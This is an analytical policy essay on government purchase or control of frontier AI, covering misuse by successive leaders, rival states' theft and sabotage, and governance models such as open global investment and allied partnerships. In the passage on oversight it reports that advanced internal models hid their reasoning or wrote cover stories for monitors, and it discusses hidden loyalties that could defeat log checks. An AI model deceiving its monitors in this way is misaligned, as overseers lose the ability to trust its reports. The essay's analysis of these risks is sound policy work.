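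Amodei prefers joint governance to government control alone, according to Bolt (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*. Earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked who might use AI to seize power, putting China's Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies last. The order suits him because he runs an AI company, but his reason is good and close to Forethought's. A company lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of the steps it would need to take to build an autocracy would be illegal or very suspicious.

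### Public ownership or competition

Ackerman would have the state take the companies from their owners. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or a few "oligarchs" will control a weapon of mass destruction. He also distrusts rules that the companies help to write. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill under which, by Ackerman's account, regulators could block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a product doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he is right to distrust the companies' role in writing the rules, because a company shouldn't have much say over when the government may stop it.

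Ackerman calls AI a dangerous business that is "embedding itself within the Security State," but his remedy, confiscation, would complete that process by giving the technology outright to the security agencies' own government. Public ownership puts the people in charge only if voters, legislators and courts can control those agencies. The Defense Production Act, which he proposes using, would also give most of the new power to the president. The act may not even permit confiscation, since its power to requisition property lapsed decades ago.

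Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, thinks this kind of control is itself the danger. He argues that government ownership threatens competition, free speech and freedom in general, whether the state takes a whole company or only some shares. Officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks broad taxes and general regulations could address worries about AI without giving officials that role.

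Thierer's argument about competition also applies to power. Several companies with similar systems can check one another's claims, and a government that abuses one supplier's model may face resistance from the others. These checks work well while the leading developers are weeks apart. If automated research gave one of them a lead of several years, leaving the market alone would leave that company with abilities that nobody else had. His case against buying is therefore weakest for systems far ahead of their rivals, which are the ones a government would most want to buy.

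### What makes a government trusted

To count as trusted, a government must be likely to stay restrained under any leader who might plausibly take office while it still depends on the system. That requires somebody outside the leader's control who can discover a grave misuse and has the legal power to order a stop to it. The people or machines that run the system must then follow that order and ignore the leader's.

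A ministry with good intentions and good security might still fail this test because its own parliament can't find out what it is doing. Within one government, a health agency that uses AI to design vaccines and publishes the results may pass while an intelligence agency fails.

Suppose a government respects its courts but faces an election. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that its current leaders have a 1% chance of gravely misusing the system and a 40% chance of losing to a party whose leaders would have a 10% chance of doing so. The overall risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%, more than four times what the seller would estimate by considering only the current leaders. Policy can also change without an election, as Anthropic learned when the Pentagon stopped accepting limits that had caused no trouble for two years.

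The election may also make the present leaders more dangerous. If they expect to lose, they have a strong reason to use the system to plan their campaign or search intelligence files for compromising material. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a head of state who controls AI development wins by landslides, prosecutes selected opponents and eventually dissolves the legislature. Elections help to make a government trustworthy only if the people in power can't use the system to win them. A seller could delay the transfer until after the vote, but the same risk would return at the next election.

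An ally with weaker protections may guard the weights well and share the seller's enemies, but that doesn't protect the ally's citizens from their own government. If its leader can dismiss judges at will, the country fails the test however friendly it is. A small ally might still be a safer buyer than the United States in one respect, because stronger countries would probably put pressure on it if it misused the system, whereas few could put pressure on the United States. The main victims of that misuse would be the ally's people, who had no say in the sale. The developer would also need its own government's consent, and that government may care more about access to the ally's military bases than about whether its courts are independent.

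If a buyer can resell or share the system, the sale is only as safe as the least trustworthy recipient. The contract could forbid resale, but the developer would have trouble enforcing this once the weights were on classified computers. The system could also spread within the buyer's country. The US military already passes surplus equipment to local police forces, and an AI system is much easier to share because it can be copied. If ten agencies receive the system and each has an independent 2% chance of gravely misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A seller that examined only the defense ministry would estimate the risk at 2%.

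No large government is certain to pass this test, and the United States has a mixed record. Its courts have ruled against the government for seizing steel mills and collecting phone records, but the phone ruling came only after years of secret collection. Calling a government "trusted" is a judgment about probability, and the decision rule should include it as the added risk of misuse.

### Leaders who come later

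The seller can't take the weights back, so it has to consider the government's later leaders as well as its current ones. If it misjudges the buyer, the consequences last as long as the system is useful.

Small risks add up over that time. If each new administration has an independent 5% chance of being both willing and able to misuse the system, the chance that at least one will do so is about 10% over the next two administrations and about 34% over the next eight. The first to succeed might never be replaced, since Davidson and colleagues think AI could let coup leaders hold on to power indefinitely.

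An authoritarian leader could still benefit from the transfer even if today's best system is outdated by the time they take office and everybody else has something better. A government that had replaced its soldiers and tax inspectors with AI wouldn't go back to employing people when the model became outdated. It would buy or build the next one. The later leader would inherit a state that no longer needed much human cooperation, along with whatever secrecy laws and emergency powers had come with the purchase. An old system is also good enough for reading the messages of citizens who have no defense against it.

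A developer might reply that the same leader could get another company's system anyway. That would reduce the harm caused by any one sale but not eliminate it, because a first large purchase sets terms that later suppliers will find hard to refuse.

### Safeguards on government AI

People who worry about coups have proposed ways to restore the checks that AI would remove. One is to train the government's AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions, so that a robot would refuse an unlawful order as a conscientious soldier would. This could even be an improvement, since plenty of human soldiers have followed illegal orders, and the threat of a court-martial or the prospect of a promotion wouldn't sway an AI.

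Forethought includes such "law-following AI" among its policy ideas, but lists basic questions that nobody has settled, such as which laws the systems should follow and how they should judge whether an action would break them. South Korea's constitution, for example, lets a president declare martial law in an emergency, so the commanders' decision partly depended on whether there was one. A leader could feed an AI system false reports of an invasion, or use another AI to search for a legal argument that the system would accept. The leader would have to persuade human commanders separately, but thousands of copies of the same model might all accept the same argument.

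A government that has the weights can train the refusals away, just as it can remove a developer's own limits on use, so this safeguard works best with hosted access. The drawback of keeping the weights with the developer is that the developer then decides which orders count as unlawful.

Amodei suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, and he would ban their use inside the country. His main concern about such weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button," as The Decoder put it. The switch would give the court or panel some control, but an enemy could try to use it too, so an army will want to protect it heavily or let the weapons keep fighting when they lose contact. Either precaution could stop a judge's order from getting through. A president could fill the panel with loyalists. The police and soldiers who enforce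 a domestic ban might also work for the person breaking it.

Another approach is to divide authority. Davidson and colleagues propose that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that important orders should pass through several officials or need their joint approval. This fails if the leader can replace those officials. It may also be hard to say how much AI is enough for a coup, since ten soldiers have overthrown a government. Commanders who all rely on the same model aren't really independent, because one hidden loyalty or software flaw in that model could affect every unit at once. Armies can avoid this by using several suppliers, provided those suppliers don't all use the same leading model to write their code.

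Amodei also wants anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A person accused of tax fraud could then use an AI lawyer as good as the AI prosecutor. An exclusive sale would prevent this wherever the government used the system it had bought, unless it let the people it acted against use that system too.

Legislatures could oversee all of this if they had the information. According to Forethought's policy ideas, the only US rule specifically on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which officials could rescind at any time. Congress could put stronger limits into the defense bill it must pass each year. It could also require agencies to keep complete logs of how they use AI, have software report suspicious activity to a committee or court, and let staff in secret programs take their concerns to Congress. AI might make oversight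 easier in some ways, since it can leave a written record of work that officials used to discuss in person.

But the records may be misleading. Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If the same developer made both the system that wrote the logs and the software that checks them, the two could share a hidden loyalty. Legislators from the president's party may not want to look closely, and legislators who do may lack the clearance or the technical staff.

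A determined leader could also abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues still think they would help, because most people who seize power probably wait for an easy opportunity. A president who had to rewrite the army's software, replace a review panel and switch off the logs would give many people reason to ask why. Congress would then need to act before he finished. South Korea's legislators had a few hours, and they acted in time partly because the people sent to stop them were reluctant.

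## How rival states respond to a government purchase

Even if Congress and the courts could restrain a government that bought a transformative system, foreign governments might not rely on those limits. They would have to plan for a rival army that had just acquired the world's best AI. So premise 4 could also fail because of how other states respond, even if nobody in the buying government misuses the system.

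Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. A state that arms itself to feel safer makes its rivals less safe, since they can't be sure it will only defend itself. They arm too, and everyone may end up in more danger, although nobody wanted a war. The dilemma is worse when defensive and offensive steps look alike. Buying an AI system to keep it from thieves looks much like buying it to use against a rival, and a government could easily have both aims.

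China and the United States already interpret each other's moves this way. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit a strategic technology. American analysts often think Beijing has effectively nationalized its AI companies, though the Cairo Review knows of no evidence that those companies are deeply involved in China's military industry.

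These suspicions also limit how much a purchase would change rivals' expectations. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese planners already see an 80% chance that the US military will use a leading American system against them, and a purchase raises their estimate to 95%. The shock would be much greater if they had thought the developer was an ordinary software company.

### Building faster, stealing more and sabotage

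A rival that feels threatened can speed up its own work. The Cairo Review lists several things that might lead Beijing to tighten its control over Chinese AI companies. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms, and Beijing might see a US purchase as such evidence. It would probably start by demanding access to models and controlling who gets chips. But tighter control could slow China down, because its best companies depend on engineers who may leave if officials direct their work.

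The rival can also try harder to steal the system. A purchase would confirm that the US government thinks the system is worth a lot of money, which a spy service might otherwise have doubted. In the first example of the decision rule, a sale cut the risk of theft from 50% to 30%, and selling was better only if the risk fell below 35%. If news of the sale led to enough extra spying to raise the risk of theft from the government from 30% to 36%, keeping the system would have been better.

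Keeping the purchase secret might not stop rivals from noticing it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. A leading AI model that suddenly disappeared from the market would be at least as conspicuous.

A rival state can sabotage the purchased system without catching up to the government that bought it. Stealing the system is only useful if the rival has enough chips to run it, while sabotage only requires stopping it from working. Better security against theft could therefore push a rival toward sabotage, if it can't get the system any other way.

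### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage will stop any state from using AI to dominate the others. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

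A state that races to build superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of the system, and may be able to disarm or dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Each state can foresee this, so it should hold back from racing.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks a rival could make. The rival's spies would first learn what to target. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt training data or quietly degrade a training run, and the developer might blame bad luck because training runs often go wrong. More open attacks would hit a data center's cooling or power supply. Further escalation could include missile strikes and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centers would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and could raise the total cost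 to several hundred billion dollars. The rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical US "Manhattan Project" for AI as a desert compound that satellites could easily spot. According to the paper, such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation, even if the US stayed ahead of China and kept control of its system.

Historical support for the theory is mixed. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China would take a much greater risk by bombing an American data center, so covert sabotage seems far more plausible than missiles. But sabotage may only delay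 a project, as Stuxnet did.

### Whether a purchase makes the system a target

On this theory, a project can be threatening whoever owns it. A private company that automated its own research and pulled years ahead would frighten Beijing too, especially if Beijing expected Washington to take over the result. But a government purchase is evidence of the buyer's intentions. A company may want to sell software to the whole world, including the rival's trading partners, while a defense ministry that buys exclusive control presumably wants an advantage over another state.

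State ownership also gives an AI system some protection. An attack on a military site is more likely to bring retaliation than a break-in at a company, which may not even report it. Even if a rival is more eager to disable a government's system than a company's, it might therefore be more afraid of being caught.

The purchase would also change how easily a saboteur could succeed. The earlier cases of theft suggested that a government guards a system best when a few hundred people run one copy on an isolated network. But one successful attack on that copy's data center could stop all use of the system. Stuxnet damaged an Iranian plant that wasn't connected to the internet, so isolation doesn't rule out an attack. Backup copies of the weights would survive, and the government could run them elsewhere if it had spare chips. Sabotage is therefore a greater threat to a government training the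 next system than to one that only wants to keep the present one.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that merely serve consumers, and to spare the latter. That would be difficult in practice because the same chips can answer customers' questions and train a military model on the same day. If the developer licensed a copy to the government and kept its public business, a rival might attack both. An exclusive sale would separate them more clearly, which would protect the developer's other customers but make the government's site easier to identify as a target.

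### What rivals can observe

Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time and don't mistake ordinary work for one. Satellites can find a large data center but can't detect a better training method, and leading developers' internal models are far stronger than their public ones. The Cairo Review expects no event as unmistakable as the first atomic test when AI begins to improve itself, and notes that nobody has clearly defined when that process takes off. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one until it was too late.

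Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could spy on most AI companies using only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. A state could also threaten sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was building a forbidden system, without revealing any secrets. They admit that this is speculative.

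Deterrence that depends on rivals being able to observe an AI project fits badly with a government purchase. A government buys the system partly to keep spies out, and if it succeeds, its rivals would have to guess what was happening inside a classified building and might assume the worst. Inspections would help, but a government that had just bought a system to protect it from China would be reluctant to accept Chinese inspectors, or software that China trusted.

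### Whether better security encourages racing

Guarding weights well could also make states race harder to build the system. If a rival can steal the winner's weights within weeks, it matters little who wins. Good security makes the lead last longer, so both sides have more to gain from winning and more to lose from falling behind.

Suppose two states are equally likely to get the system first. For each month that only one has it, that state gains 10 units and the other loses 10. A crash program costs 20 units and raises a state's chance of getting the system first from 50% to 70%. If the second state can steal the system after a month, getting it first rather than second is worth 20 units, so the program is worth only 0.2 × 20 = 4 and neither state starts one. If security preserves the lead for seven months, getting it first is worth 140 units and the program is worth 28. Both states then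 start one, which returns their chances to 50%, so each has spent 20 units without gaining an advantage and may also have skipped safety tests.

Once somebody is ahead, good security has the opposite effect, because a leader with a secure seven-month lead can spend three months on safety tests and still be four months ahead. This is part of Aschenbrenner's case for security.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different stages of the race. With China roughly seven months behind, better American security would give American developers room to slow down, but it would also give China a stronger reason to speed up or sabotage them.

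A state that is ahead of its rivals may not use its lead to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who fear losing the race will accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of the system. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A defense ministry might be worse than a company at waiting because its job is to focus on rivals, though it doesn't need to launch a product before its money runs out.

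### A state as a party to an agreement

State ownership could also make the race easier to stop. A company can only promise to stop its own work, and competitors may not follow, but its home government can sign a treaty, send inspectors and punish anyone who breaks the rules.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI think superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition, led by both governments, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Training R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took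 roughly four times the upper limit, so the ban would stop the training of new models on that scale. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

None of this requires the state to own a developer. Scher and colleagues propose that governments impose the limits on private companies by law, and buying one company wouldn't bind the others. Ownership might make inspection a little easier, because the government could open its own data center without a court fight. But the government would also have more to lose from a treaty, which would restrict its own new weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that armies would voluntarily give up the abilities they want most.

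A government also needs people who can carry out the agreements its leaders sign. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders' approval creates "a channel rather than a process". Buying a developer could bring in some of that expertise if the staff stayed, but it wouldn't prevent a later president from abandoning the agreement.

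### What the United States and China put in writing

The United States and China were able to hold talks on AI in autumn 2026 while leaving their leading developers in private hands. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, called them the first official talks between the two governments devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Economic officials met in New York before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington and discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

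Both governments then published nearly identical commitments, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which could be useful if a data center failed and its owner suspected sabotage. But the commitments don't limit what either country may build, buy or steal, and in the same month US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

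Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should keep AI under human control and guard against its risks. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

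The promise closest to arms control came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying at one point that the agreement covers "any military decisions", which would include a single drone choosing a target, and at another that it covers only a "major military operation". China's written account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

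Bessent also said that American developers needed to keep their lead, and earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents abroad. The two governments were discussing safety while still racing each other. Their agreements are some evidence that a state can negotiate without owning its developers, but they are too modest to show whether it could enforce a real limit on those developers.

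### Allies that are left out

An American purchase would also worry friendly governments. They might welcome a stronger protector, but an exclusive sale could cut their hospitals, companies and armies off from a system they already used. These governments would have no vote on how the United States used the system. If the United States ran copies in data centers on their territory, the host countries could also become targets for sabotage.

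Allies that lose access to an American AI system may build their own, as Britain did with the atomic bomb. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to continue the cooperation after the war. Congress largely ended it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Most members knew nothing of the agreement. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. If allies did the same with AI, there would be more systems to steal and more competitors in the race.

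Few allies could build models as good as those of the leading American developers, but allies could turn to Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. The Cairo Review argues that the temporary restriction on Fable 5 already makes the Chinese models more attractive abroad, because Washington can't delay or withdraw them. In July 2026 China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. America's closest allies may distrust Chinese software too much to do the same.

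Some allies have a stronger bargaining position. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Either could ask for access to the system in return for continued supply. Most other allies would have to accept what they were offered, and an agreement between the United States and China might not help them. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, those two countries would initially be the only members of the council in charge, and reluctant countries could face sanctions.

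Washington could reassure its allies by giving them hosted access to the purchased system. The allies would then depend on the US government, just as the Pentagon would depend on a developer that hosted its AI, and Washington could disconnect them during a dispute.

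## Arrangements between outright sale and private control

An ally whose access Washington could cut off at any time might prefer to own part of the project. A developer might also want a shared arrangement, in which the state guards the weights while the company keeps its business and some say over how people use the system. Several proposals divide custody, use rights, decision rights and profits between companies and states. The US government has been building the least ambitious of these since mid-2026, and part of it already exists.

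### Private companies under state review

Under soft nationalization, the company keeps custody and profits while the state gradually takes over decision rights. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a channel for the government to get early access to AI models. The NSA uses secret benchmarks to test how good models are at cyberattack, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government also helps choose those partners.

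An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and the final order rules out mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it builds significant institutions (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). A later president who wanted to make review compulsory would already have the testers and the procedure in place.

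The order promises appropriate confidentiality and protection for intellectual property, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that wants the kind of secrecy guarantee Monsanto relied on would need a separate signed agreement.

The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 came through a different legal route, which *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a set of export limits that also covered Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. Four weeks after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory preclearance, his administration was clearing two models for wider access. This brief pause resembled those that are normal for aircraft and drugs when a flaw is suspected, except that the NSA's tests for AI are classified, while an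 aircraft maker knows beforehand which tests its plane must pass.

### From the AI Force to a deadline for auditors

On September 19, Trump said he wanted an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force, as Pantazi (2026) reported in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*. Congress created the Space Force in 2019 as a branch of the military. On October 4, Trump announced a much smaller body, which The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) describes as a task force for coordinating the administration's approach to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

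A task force of existing officials has only the powers that its members and the president already had, and it can't buy a developer without money from Congress. But Clayton oversees the agencies that know most about foreign spies, so he could arrange protection for a developer's weights and keep the arrangement secret more easily than a commerce official could.

Between the two announcements, Trump got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign a one-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early December the Force gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin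 and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), which apparently made part of the accord mandatory.

Congress was also considering three bills that would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, the United States moved from voluntary early access to something close to a permit in six months, without a new law. Representative Lori Trahan's milder FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

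The strongest of the three is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It is the only one with support from both parties, though just one Republican backs it. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, which would address the worry that executives might keep their most capable system to themselves. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, limit how fast a developer's models improve. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

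So far the state's say over releases has grown more than the protection it visibly provides. Officials can learn from a release review what a model can do, but the review doesn't keep spies away from the weights, and each evaluator or auditor with access is one more person to vet. A June memo comes closest to what a worried developer needs, directing agencies to guard leading models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Nearly six months later, Anthropic still delayed its next model, partly to improve security.

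The developer isn't paid for the decision rights it loses, and it has little leverage to keep them because the government can do without any one supplier. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) argues for stopping this process before the state takes over the companies. In his model, companies keep custody of the system and run it, investors around the world share the profits and some of the control, and the host government regulates the companies but promises not to expropriate them. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model.

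His main example is a listed American company, "AGI Corp". Anyone can buy its shares, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. All shares earn profits, but some carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000. The company could reserve the shares with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The US government could still block a product, halt development until the company met a safety standard, or vet staff to keep out spies. It would give up the option of nationalizing the company, taxing it punitively or forcing foreigners to sell their shares. In one version the government helps a single company gain a large lead, while in another several companies compete.

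Bostrom argues against expropriation first on the grounds that courts and investors have tested property law for centuries, whereas a new body designed to govern AI would be untested. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they also have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. A rival state that can invest has somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the company, though Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own projects.

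He also argues that nationalization would be less fair than it sounds, because it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). If Americans owned the project in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for global stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further.

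The comparison works better for money than for control. Suppose founders hold a million shares with 1,000 votes each and the public holds 900 million shares with one vote each. The founders then own about 0.1% of the shares but have a majority of the votes, 1 billion of 1.9 billion. Bostrom stresses that his vote numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders would have to agree to spread them.

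*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) collects the main criticisms of the model and Bostrom's replies. Critics doubt that even the US government can credibly promise not to seize a company. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is to be adopted, not whether it is desirable, and that demand for US government bonds shows investors still trust the government. The comparison with bonds favors his case, because a government that defaults soon pays more to borrow, while one that seizes a single AI company might not. The evidence since he wrote is mixed. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but investors still bought the company's shares afterward.

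Other critics object that the model does nothing about misuse or AI that escapes control, and doesn't lead toward a pause. Bostrom thinks governments could add rules to address most of this, though he agrees that a pause would need a different proposal. The writer Wei Dai objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that punishing people afterward for following today's incentives might be bad, and that moral blame is a better tool. He would accept higher taxes, but not close to 100%. Dai's objection applies more strongly to future investors than to past ones, because a promise never to expropriate would raise the reward for starting a risky project now.

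Foreign ownership could also make seizure more tempting. If foreigners owned 60% of AGI Corp, a president could take most of its value from people who can't vote against him. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests spreading data centers across several countries, which could seize them if Washington broke its promises. But every extra site gives thieves another target, and some host governments might fail the test for a trusted government. Bostrom accepts the idea only as far as security allows, which may not be very far for a transformative system.

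Bostrom expects AI companies to be more politically exposed than defense contractors, which protect themselves partly by putting factories in important political districts. An AI company might make enormous profits with few employees while the public blamed it for lost jobs. He also thinks AI could advance too fast for ordinary regulation, so the company might need regular meetings with a government task force, or officials on its premises. With those additions, his model would be much like soft nationalization, except that the company would have more shareholders.

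### A partnership led by the United States

Another proposal would make allied governments co-owners. Bostrom cites a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar that takes Intelsat as a model for governing AGI. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Comsat, a private company, represented the United States and initially held about 61% of Intelsat. It had ordinary shareholders, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

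In an AI version, the partnership would have custody of the weights, and members would vote on their use and release and divide the profits according to what each invested. The developer could take Comsat's role and receive shares instead of a single payment. If the United States had 60% of the votes and a release needed 70%, the president would need at least one ally's support.

That veto means little if all the weights and chips are in the United States, where a president could ignore the vote. The partners could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five members so that any three could rebuild it. If thieves had an independent 10% chance of stealing each member's part, their chance of getting three or more would be just under 1%. But a running system has to hold its weights in usable form, so neither an intruder in the data center nor a country whose soldiers surrounded the building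 would need the key.

Sharing also weakens vetting. The United States relied on Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy. A developer that joined to avoid theft would have to trust every member's security service. Rivals would probably start their own projects. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up Intersputnik with its allies in 1971, though communications satellites were much less frightening than transformative AI would be.

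### A single government project

In a centralized project, the state has custody of the AI and decides on its use and release, and the companies become contractors. This goes further than an exclusive sale because it also covers the staff and the systems they build next. The companies might still do much of the work. During the Manhattan Project, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

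A modern developer would want more than a dollar. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Buying OpenAI at that price and Anthropic at its value after its first day of trading would cost about 45% of a year's federal spending, and Google would still have a leading model. Only hiring the companies for a project would cost far less, but they could keep building systems for themselves.

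Merging the leading developers into one project would end the race among them, whereas buying one company would not. Without the pressure of that race, the project could stop when it reached one of the risk thresholds proposed in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. However, the merger would also remove the rival systems that might expose a hidden loyalty or a false safety claim.

The emergency pause depends on someone outside the chain of command knowing when to call for it. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Harry Truman, then vice president, didn't learn of it until Roosevelt's death made him president. A better design would copy the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators but have them report to Congress as well as to the executive. A president could still remove them, but Congress would know.

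### An international project

An international body could instead hold the weights, with member states voting on their use and sharing the benefits. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and its convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results available. CERN is a good model for sharing the cost of expensive machines, but an AI project that published its weights would give them to anyone who might otherwise try to steal them.

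The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. The United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the plan failed. An AI version would face the same argument about who goes first. It would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count dismantled bombs but can't confirm that a developer or its government has deleted every copy of a file.

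Bostrom doubts that those who now hold power would agree to a project run by the United Nations, or that such a project could move fast enough to compete. He also asks how it would keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. A project with fewer members would be easier to secure but would exclude more states.

Including the rival government in an international project would reduce its reasons to steal or sabotage the system, but would also give it a share in the system. If the developer worried about theft because it feared a reckless race, joint control might solve the problem. But if the developer didn't want that government to have the system at all, the project would bring about part of what the developer was trying to prevent.

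### The arrangements compared

In the table, (E) marks entries based mainly on past events, and (A) marks those based on argument. Some of the evidence comes from a single case or from another technology.

| Arrangement | Protection from theft | Developer's say over use | Payment | Concentration of power | Rivals' likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full private control | Weak for research secrets (E); probably weak for weights (A) | Strong on its own servers (E) | Sales (E) | Executives hold the system, under a stronger state (A) | Distillation, as US agencies allege (E) |
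| Private ownership under state review | Better if the state also guards the site (A) | Reduced when officials restrict a model (E) | Sales, with nothing for lost control (E) | Shared, but moving toward the executive branch (A) | Suspicion that the state already controls the company (E) |
| Open global investment | No better in itself; worse with sites abroad (A) | Strong within the law (A) | Share sales and profits (E) | Lower for profits; depends on votes for control (A) | Some investment, but also their own projects (A) |
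| Allied partnership | More people and sites to vet (E) | One voice among several (A) | Shares in the project (A) | Lower if allies can really block a decision (A) | A competing project (E) |
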